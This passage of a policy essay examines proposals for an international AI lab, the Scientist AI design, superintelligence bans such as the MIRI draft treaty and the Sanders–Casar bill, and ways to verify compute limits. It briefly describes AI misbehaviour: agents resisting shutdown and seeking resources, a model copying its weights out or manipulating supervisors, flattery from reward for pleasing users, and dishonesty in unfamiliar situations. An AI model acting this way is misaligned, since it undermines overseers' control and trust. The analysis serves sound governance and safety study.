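CERN is a particularly poor model for secrecy. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results public. It has kept to this tradition in AI. When CERN agreed in October 2026 to develop a physics model with the French company Mistral, its chief information officer said the whole physics community should be able to share the results, according to Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. MAGIC, by contrast, would require computers with no connection to outside networks and could send scientists to prison for revealing classified work.

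Hausenloy and colleagues point out that CERN and ITER keep control of a technology by concentrating costly equipment in one place. But no law forbids another country from building a rival collider or fusion reactor. Their control depends on the equipment being expensive, and AI companies have shown that they can afford to build frontier AI.

The biggest difference between AI and particle physics is military value. A government won't lose a war because a foreign laboratory finds a new particle first, but it might fear losing one because a foreign laboratory is ahead in AI. This is one reason the Initiative prefers the Baruch Plan as its precedent, although states never adopted the plan. Joint projects can also be slow. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, and the reactor is still unfinished. CERN is a fairly good model for a lab that does open safety research, but a lab with a monopoly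 would be more like a weapons programme under international control.

### What could make its AI safe

Scientists in a lab owned by several governments would face the same technical problem of controlling a model as those in private companies. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they had little empirical evidence for safer designs. The reliability of MAGIC's rule of proving safety before moving on would therefore depend on the methods its scientists could find.

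One candidate for the joint laboratory is Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed as an alternative to AI agents. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off and to gain resources, because both help it reach the goal. Scientist AI would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. People could use it to speed up science, check the actions of agents, or build stronger AI more safely.

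An ordinary language model learns to imitate text, including people's lies and ambitions. For Scientist AI's training data, software would first turn a forum post claiming that a drug cures cancer into the statement that a certain user made this claim on a certain date. That statement is true even if the drug is useless. The system would then separately estimate the probability that the drug cures cancer, using all the evidence.

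It could estimate a probability directly or by considering possible explanations and averaging over them. Suppose an agent wants to install an update on a hospital's computers, and Scientist AI has to estimate the chance that this will shut down the patient monitors. It considers whether the monitors share a network with those computers, and gives this a probability of 20%. If they do, it puts the chance of a shutdown at 50%, and if they don't, at 5%. The overall chance is then

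0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14, or 14%.

If the direct estimate were 3%, a guardrail that blocked anything above 10% would allow the update based on that estimate but block it based on the other. (The real design compares the odds of harm with the odds if the system withholds its answer.) Training would penalise such contradictions. Current language models are not trained this way, and *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier findings that their probability judgements break even simple rules, such as the rule that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%.

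Scientist AI's training would also not depend on what happens after people use its answers. A company that rewards a model for pleasing users may teach it to flatter or manipulate them. Scientist AI would learn only to explain a fixed set of data, so training would not reward it for changing the world.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this into a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

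P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* and *C* are defined using a huge hypothetical collection of randomly initialised predictors, sorted into groups with similar training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training could multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If *C* were 100 million, the bound would rise to 10%.

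The paper argues that *R* is tiny because serious harm would usually take many coordinated false answers, and that *C* is small because training never rewards such coordination. These arguments are reasonable, but they are not measurements of *R* or *C* in a trained system. The bound also leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. For example, a government could remove the guardrail, repeatedly ask the predictor which move was most likely to disable an enemy's power grid, and act on the answers.

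Honesty is also hard to verify. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that an agent may learn to give true answers in training and still become dishonest in unfamiliar situations. Bengio and colleagues reply that their system would have to state its explanations in ordinary sentences and would be penalized if their probabilities were inconsistent. They admit that the system might still hold beliefs it could not express in words.

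LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, had not finished the system by late 2026. The 2026 paper states what the data-labelling software must do but gives no complete algorithm for it. In July, the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources to train and evaluate what LawZero (2026) called "core components". In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described LawZero as building the system. Scientist AI has a detailed theory, and work on its parts is under way, but no one has publicly demonstrated that a complete version is both safe and as capable as frontier models.

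In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero (LawZero, 2026). This is less than 2% of what the Initiative wanted for its lab, and it does not make LawZero a joint lab. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero is a non-profit partly to insulate itself from government pressure. States can evidently fund safety research together without first agreeing on how to run a laboratory.

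### Would the lab add to the danger?

A joint lab could speed up the race it is meant to end. If the Initiative's lab came close to the frontier while private companies and rival states kept developing AI, they would have one more competitor to beat. *Taking control* answers that a worldwide compute cap would free the lab from the race. This argument works only if the cap holds, so it applies to a lab with a monopoly but not to one that only supplies its members.

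Safety research has a milder version of the problem, because a reliable guardrail might persuade companies to release agents they would otherwise have held back. Besides advocating this research, Bengio wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable AI, according to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*.

Any lab with valuable models risks theft, since a thief can copy the weights without removing the original. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites research by RAND, an American think tank, which found that companies may need government help to stop a determined state. A state-backed lab could receive that help, but an international one would also have staff and officials from many countries, any of whom might be spies.

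To protect its research, MAGIC would isolate its computers and monitor its scientists' private lives. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, which kept its nature secret despite employing about 130,000 people at its peak. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs was passing the project's secrets to the Soviet Union, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that wide membership conflicts with security, so they would let many states join the ban but admit few people to the most sensitive research.

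If technically feasible, Forethought would encrypt a model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least two-thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to unlock the model. The data centre running the model would still need the weights, so it could remain a target even if each founder guarded its piece well.

A successful monopoly would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Forethought would give the United States 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, and the remaining 23% would be sold in stages. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the vote.

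That limit would not hold if unsold shares carried no votes, because the United States would then begin with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. The same would happen if companies bought all the shares on sale, because companies get no votes. Forethought's main proposal prevents this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders, but the voting rule in its draft treaty omits that condition. The treaty would need to include it to give the other founders a dependable veto.

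Forethought's plan adds a physical check by placing half the data centres outside the United States and letting leaders of every founding country shut the centres down with a kill switch. This would make a sudden American takeover harder, though a government that controlled a site might find a way to disable its switch. Forethought still prefers this plan to an American project with no foreign partners, which would have fewer checks.

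Broader membership does not give complete protection either. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that its organisation might one day decide, after wide consultation, to relax its requirements on loss of control or even release a superintelligence on purpose. States that joined to prevent this would want the treaty to forbid it, or at least to give them a veto.

The lab could have an accident before it released anything. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a model might copy its own weights to outside computers during training or manipulate the people supervising it. The concern is not only theoretical, since the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test. A monopoly would also have no lawful competitor whose researchers might notice its mistakes.

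Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards for a possible American government project, but most would suit an international one. Scientists would report dangerous abilities through an emergency channel modelled on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Before each new stage of development, the team would have to make a positive case that going ahead was safe.

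The lab would also test its models each time their effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew by a set factor. In 2025 this factor was 2 at OpenAI, 4 at Anthropic and 6 at Google DeepMind. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, the lab would run six rounds of tests using OpenAI's factor, three using Anthropic's and two using Google DeepMind's.

Both technical staff and leaders could order an emergency pause. No lawful rival would overtake a secure monopoly during a pause, but a lab with competitors would fall behind each time it paused, and its managers would be tempted to explain away a bad result. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over new training runs. In an international lab, the treaty would have to grant that authority, and member governments would have to respect it even when impatient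 for their share of the benefits.

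## What exactly would be banned

If one laboratory is to have a monopoly on dangerous AI, the law must define what everyone else is forbidden to do. Lawmakers would ideally ban any AI that could disempower humanity, but they cannot wait for a system to do so as proof that it could. Detailed plans therefore ban something earlier and easier to observe, such as very large training runs. Any such substitute allows some dangerous work and prohibits some harmless work.

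### Calls, a bill and a draft treaty

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. A draft Senate bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes this wording and names Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, among the statement's supporters. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched a month before the statement, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, but left them to choose the limits. Neither appeal provides the test that a criminal law needs for telling a forbidden system from a permitted one.

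Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar changed the definition in their proposed US ban on superintelligence within three weeks. Their summary of 3 September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed banning AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Chatbots already on sale might have met that description. The version they introduced on 23 September covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A court would still have to decide which humans to compare the system with, since a model could easily beat the average adult in most domains and lose to a specialist in every one.

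Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had issued safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the bill carries prison terms of up to 20 years and was unlikely to pass Congress. Casar said it would immediately stop AI from being able to develop biochemical weapons or replace humans in developing new AI (*Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Orlando Advocate).

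In September President Trump ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, Common Dreams reported. An American ban on superintelligence could now be read as a ban on AI in general unless it defined the term.

The most complete international text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. It is meant to show what the prohibition in the October statement, which tens of thousands of people had signed, could look like in practice. It defines superintelligence as AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could apply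 that definition to a model before training it, so anyone who breaks the agreement's limits without authorisation is legally presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. An inspector then has to prove only that the developer exceeded a numerical limit.

### Six things a law could forbid

| Object of the ban | What it catches | What it misses | Harmless work it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above a compute threshold | Very large training runs, before the model exists | Efficient small models, and old models with better tools | Large models for medicine or translation |
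| Dangerous capabilities | Any system with the forbidden ability, whatever its size | Abilities that testers overlook or discover too late | Defensive work, such as finding software flaws in order to repair them |
| Automated AI research | AI systems that design their successors | The same advances when people make them | Automated safety research and some ordinary programming |
| Certain kinds of research | New methods that would make other limits obsolete | Secret work by a few people on ordinary computers | University work on cheaper training |
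| Deployment | Sale and public use | Accidents, theft and internal use before release | Useful products that are waiting for approval |
| Possession of large chip clusters | The capacity for any large training run | Small clusters, and gains from better methods | Scientific computing and everyday AI services |

A ban on deployment would restrict developers the least. It suits dangers that come from customers, such as someone using a model to plan a crime. But it comes too late to prevent loss of control, which can happen before a model is deployed. For example, it would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

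A ban on dangerous capabilities would most directly target what people fear, and Scher and colleagues would prefer it. They based their ban on compute instead because no one can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. Under a capability ban, a developer could train a model in good faith, discover that it has a forbidden ability and then have to delete it. The Sanders–Casar bill provides for this by having the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. But by then someone may have copied the weights, or the model may already have acted.

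A ban on automated AI research is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve their own design and build their successors without human involvement. It would clearly apply to a system that chooses its own experiments, runs them and trains the next model, but not to a programmer who asks a chatbot to fix one line of training code. Most real work would fall between these cases. A company could keep a person nominally involved by having them approve every proposal without reading it, so a law would have to specify what that person must understand and decide.

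Scher and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by proposing to stop the training of stronger models. In August 2025 they thought existing systems were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. They warned that if stronger systems appeared before an agreement, governments would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them. Use is harder to control because the same chips and the same model can serve a bank and an AI laboratory on the same day.

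Limits on computing capacity can be simple to write. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt the construction or upgrading of all new AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The bill would slow growth in the total number of chips, but a company could still use an existing data centre for the largest training run in history. The bill would also delay a new data centre that a hospital group wanted only for reading X-rays.

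### The limits in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues combine restrictions on training, chips and research. Their draft sets these limits on training and chips:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| A training run of up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The state reports the code, the data and the expected compute in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
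| A run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| A cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared facility under monitoring |

The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia that performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision the draft uses to count operations. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own a cluster that large. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, 10²³ in 73 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Real training runs are slower. The chip limit supports the training limit because anyone with an undeclared cluster of legal size would need years to complete a forbidden run.

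The upper threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP, is the same as MAGIC's and a thousand times lower than Forethought's. Developers had already passed it by a wide margin. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models exceeded it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with openly available weights, at about 3 × 10²⁴. People could go on using these models, but the separate limit on further training would prevent them from retraining the models heavily. Setting the upper threshold this low leaves room for error, since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need.

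The restrictions on research go further than anything in the Sanders–Casar summaries. They cover four kinds of work:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would greatly raise its abilities or cut the compute it needs;
- ways to train a model across many scattered computers, outside monitored facilities;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

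An international technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which states must monitor, and prohibited research, which they must stop. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing prohibited research. A doctoral student who found a way to train language models with a tenth of the compute might break the law by telling her supervisor, although the draft would require a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. Research on particular applications, such as drugs, materials and climate, would stay legal if it did not advance general AI abilities.

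Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They defend it here by arguing that AI improves through both more compute and better methods, so if only one were limited, AI could still improve through the other.

### Why fixed thresholds lose force

Suppose a dangerous ability needs 10²⁷ FLOP today and the law forbids training above 10²⁴. The law has a thousandfold safety margin. If better methods divide the required compute by *r* every year, the margin disappears after

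*t* = log 1,000 / log *r* years.

Scher and colleagues use *r* = 3, citing a 2024 study by Ho and co-authors. At that rate the margin lasts 6.3 years. The table also includes three faster, hypothetical rates to show how much depends on the estimate. The third column applies to the MIRI draft, where the forbidden level is a hundred times the level that needs no report. The last column shows the result if a ban halves the pace, so that each year's improvement takes two years.

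| Yearly fall in required compute | Thousandfold fall | Hundredfold fall | Thousandfold fall at half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 12.6 years |
| 6 times | 3.9 years | 2.6 years | 7.7 years |
| 16 times | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 5.0 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 3.4 years |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer could match one of today's forbidden models after about four years with a training run that needed no permission and took sixteen H100s about a week. The chip limit would also weaken. After one year, about five chips would do the work of today's sixteen, and after two and a half years, a single chip would. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued.

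Average rates of progress also hide sudden jumps. Ho and co-authors estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Inspectors might get little warning of another such discovery.

Estimates of *r* depend heavily on what researchers count. One study might measure how much compute a model needs to predict text equally well when trained from scratch. Another might use test scores and include gains from better data, from imitating a stronger model's answers, or from letting the model work longer on each question. The second would probably find a faster fall in the compute needed, but some of its gains require a stronger model to imitate. Because these studies measure different things, their rates should not be averaged together.

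A ban would probably slow the fall. Researchers need large experiments to learn whether a method that works on a small model also works on a big one, and companies would have less reason to pay for research into such methods. The MIRI draft would also outlaw much of this research. Yet researchers can make some discoveries on small machines, and existing models could help them. No one has observed progress under such a ban, so it is only an assumption that the pace would halve.

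Officials could lower the thresholds as methods improved. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower them immediately in an urgent case, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under the rules.

### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants governments to slow AI development without stopping it. In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November he proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, safety standards that rise with a model's abilities, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

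The speed limit would require a company that trained a model greatly advancing the frontier to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Human researchers would use the time to study the new model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which it may still use models for security and safety research if it considers them safe. Amodei said this delay could grow over time (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)). The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.

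A wait slows progress more when new models arrive more often. If a company trains one every six months, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of capability research for 8% of that time, and a 90-day wait for about half. The company could use the previous model during the wait.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology offers great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build it safely.

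The first reason is strong against a pause by one country but much weaker against an agreement that also binds China. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would not, his case rests on the benefits and on his confidence in safety, which Mowshowitz says Amodei's essay does not explain.

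Other critics consider the wait too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Anthropic's model Claude once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The longer delay is substantial, but short compared with the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt might need.

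Common Dreams collected further replies. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulators cannot judge models case by case, because nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. They warned that companies might then carry on dangerously with official approval. Charlie Bullock of the legal policy group LawAI liked many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. He said the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted did none of what the essay describes.

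Bullock's complaint is about Anthropic's conduct and isn't an argument against the speed limit. Westover and Sheffield's objection is more damaging, because an agency would need reliable evidence to decide whether to extend a wait. A fixed wait avoids that decision and guarantees researchers time, but they may understand the model no better at the end of it.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a public health institute wants to use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model on protein and genetic data to design vaccines. A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish the training in 35 days. The model could not do unrelated tasks, such as writing a contract or planning a journey.

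The MIRI draft would forbid this run by default. The technical body could exempt it, since the draft's exceptions include medical technology, but either the United States or China could veto the exemption. The institute's foreign rivals might therefore have a say in its research.

The model would not meet the first part of the Sanders–Casar definition, because it would not exceed people in most domains. It is less clear whether it would meet the second part, the capability to destroy humanity. A model that designs vaccines might also help someone design a virus, and lawyers could argue over whether this gives the model itself that capability. Amodei's waiting period would not apply unless the institute used the model to build better AI, although his safety standards might. In this case, a compute threshold works better as a reason to review the model than as the final test of whether to ban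 it. The regulator should then look at which biological tasks the model can do and who would have access to it.

In the second case, a company trains a small general-purpose model with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the level at which the MIRI draft requires a report, then improves it in repeated rounds of further training. The draft's limits apply to each run, so a hundred runs just below 10²² FLOP would together approach the forbidden 10²⁴ without requiring a report. These runs would take about two years on sixteen H100s. A larger cluster would be faster, but the company would have to declare it and accept monitoring. Negotiators could close most of this gap by applying the limits to the total training each model receives.

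The company could also leave the weights unchanged and give the model better software tools or more time on each problem. That involves no training, so no training threshold applies. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the research restrictions should cover new methods for running models as well as for training them. But a company that only bought more chip time for a known method would be doing no research, so those restrictions would not apply.

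A capability rule could cover both kinds of improvement if someone retested the model afterwards. The summary of 3 September included systems that people could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, but the definition in the release of 23 September does not mention them. Restoring that wording would help with small models, but it would also make a developer responsible for what strangers might later do with its weights. For models that stay on a company's own computers, a regulator could license the model and its tools together and require new tests whenever either changed substantially.

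## How violations could be detected

A limit on training will deter few developers if nobody can tell when they have crossed it. The parties to a ban would have to check on one another, including some with the money and skills of a major state. Most plans for these checks begin with chips.

### Why chips are the usual point of control

Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms and chips. People can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere, but chips are physical objects that officials can locate and count. Very few companies can make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper for the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, reports that TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The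 paper judges a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible at present. Very large collections of chips are also hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat.

An inspectorate that tracked chips to detect violations would have to follow new chips from the factory, find those already in use, and check that the chips it knew about were doing only permitted work. It would have to succeed at all three tasks, because even perfect monitoring of every declared data centre would be of little use if a state kept 50,000 chips in an undeclared one.

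### Registers, declarations and inspections

A chip register is a list of AI chips, their owners and their locations, which owners must update whenever they sell or move a chip. New chips are the easy part. Fewer than 20 factories make them, so inspectors could record each chip on the day it was finished, as Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend. (Scher later led the work on the MIRI draft treaty.)

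Chips sold before the register began are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research institute Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, traced 15.7 million to a company and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch had traced just 15% of the total to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

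Each state would therefore declare which data centres held AI chips and how many chips each one held. Scher and Thiergart advise against making data centres the main target of the search. The world has tens of thousands of them, most contain no AI chips, and some run classified government networks that no state would open to foreigners. It is easier to track the chips and visit the places where owners say they are.

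During a visit, inspectors would pick declared chips at random and compare their identifying numbers with the register. If a site declared 10,000 chips but had secretly moved 100 of them elsewhere, a random sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Small diversions are harder to detect. If the site had moved only 10 chips, the same sample would include none of them about 74% of the time. Cameras and guarded exits would help between visits, and nuclear arms treaties offer a precedent for two rivals monitoring a site jointly.

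All of this can be done with existing technology, but only if governments let foreign inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart argue that access and technology can often replace each other, so the more often a state lets inspectors visit, the fewer sophisticated devices are needed to monitor it.

### Devices on and beside the chip

An on-chip mechanism is a security feature inside a chip that could, for example, confirm the chip's location without a visit. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Servers in several places can narrow this down to a rough location, which a government might prefer to an exact one because it would reveal the region but not the building.

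The method depends on each chip's key staying secret, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys against a determined state. They also discuss chips that need a digital licence to run. An authority would license each chip for a fixed amount of computation, and the chip would stop when its licence ran out. If this worked reliably, inspectors would have less need to know where each chip was, because a stolen one would soon be useless.

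A Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts the security in a separate processor next to the AI chip. An enclosure around both would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. The extra processor could check the chip's memory against the work its owner had declared, or control which other chips it could communicate with. Technicians could add some versions to chips already in use, so governments would not have to wait for new chips to replace the old ones.

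In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are sceptical of new on-chip features. Nobody can examine the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival could not be sure that a feature did only what its maker claimed. New chips would also take several years to make up a large share of the world's total. They see more promise in simple equipment elsewhere in the data centre, such as in its network. Older factories could make this equipment, both sides could inspect it, and it might need only several months of focused development, though rivals might still not trust it.

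### Checks on the work itself

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can investigate how the chips have been used. In compute accounting, an operator reports every job and the chip time it took. Inspectors verify as much of this as they can, then work out whether the unexplained time would have been enough for a forbidden training run.

Take a site with 1,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of this. In a year of about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the site performs

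1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If inspectors can account for 95% of that, the other 5% is about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. This is below the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the MIRI draft bans a training run, but well above the level at which it requires a report. At a site with 10,000 chips, the same 5% would be about six times the banned amount, so inspectors would have to account for a greater share of the computing at larger sites.

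Inspectors could verify a job by rerunning part of it, but the code, data and weights are often valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would jointly build and guard. When a job runs, the operator's equipment produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that is calculated from the data but does not reveal it. Later the operator brings the data to the neutral centre, where software checks that it matches the string, tests it against the rules, and reports only the result.

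*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would produce such strings. It would tap every cable between a data centre and the outside world and record a string for all the traffic. Inspectors could demand the data behind randomly chosen records. If an operator had falsified one record in every thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one, however much traffic the site handled. Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. The device would make it hard to get the results of hidden work out of a known site, but it would not help with sites that inspectors don't know about.

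Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method, in which a data centre arranges its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the far larger volume of numbers that groups of chips exchange when they train a big model together. Inspectors would need to check only the networking equipment, not the work the chips are doing. The method suits a site that serves customers, but it would also prevent large training runs that the rules allow.

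A chip's electricity use can also help reveal hidden training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a recent AI chip, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work (answering requests and sitting idle), so that it would flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including disguised training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds.

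These results are impressive, but the experiment covered only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapted to it. The method also needs an accurate initial recording of the permitted work. Power readings are less informative about how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that, in the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work exceeding a machine's entire declared capacity. Adding the strictest other checks, including reruns of the declared work, cut this to about 6%.

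### Staff, informants and spies

A secret AI project needs engineers, electricians and people to buy the equipment, and any of them might report it. If 200 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. The true chances could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal staff and could threaten their families.

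*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six layers of verification: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to provide largely independent evidence, so that a flaw in the chips, for example, would not also discredit the interviews. The paper calls for whistleblowing to be narrow in scope and out of public view, to limit the exposure of legitimate secrets. In interviews, inspectors would look for inconsistencies between people's accounts. How well whistleblowing and interviews work depends on how many people are involved and how well they lie.

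Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and study satellite images without the other state's consent. Their evidence is harder to use in public, since a government may not want to reveal how it got the evidence and other countries may not take its word. Harack and colleagues think spying can show the broad features of a rival's AI programme, such as its investment in chips and power stations, but cannot reliably track every computation. They would use it mainly to check whether a state's declarations are complete.

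### How visible a hidden site would be

The 1,000-chip site from the accounting example would be a modest building. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts (MW), so one with 1,000 would need about 1.2 MW, roughly as much as 1,100 American homes. At the 2025 price used for the MIRI draft's chip limit, the chips would cost about $31 million, which most governments and many companies could afford.

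The importance of such a site depends on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. One is the MIRI draft. Of the other three, one sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP and two set it at 10²⁷. The table applies the assumptions of the accounting example to each limit and adds Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what an observer could see.

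| Limit on training | Chips that would reach it in a year | Power | What an outside observer might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 80 | 0.1 MW | Very little; the equipment would fit in a shipping container |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 800 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 80,000 | 95 MW | A large industrial site with unusual cooling |

A low limit is much harder to police. Satellites could probably find a site that broke the highest limit, but one that broke only the lowest would look like any of thousands of ordinary buildings. The problem gets worse as better methods reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs.

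Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can detect data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 chips. They rely on one open analysis, in which software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the analysis covered data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go undetected.

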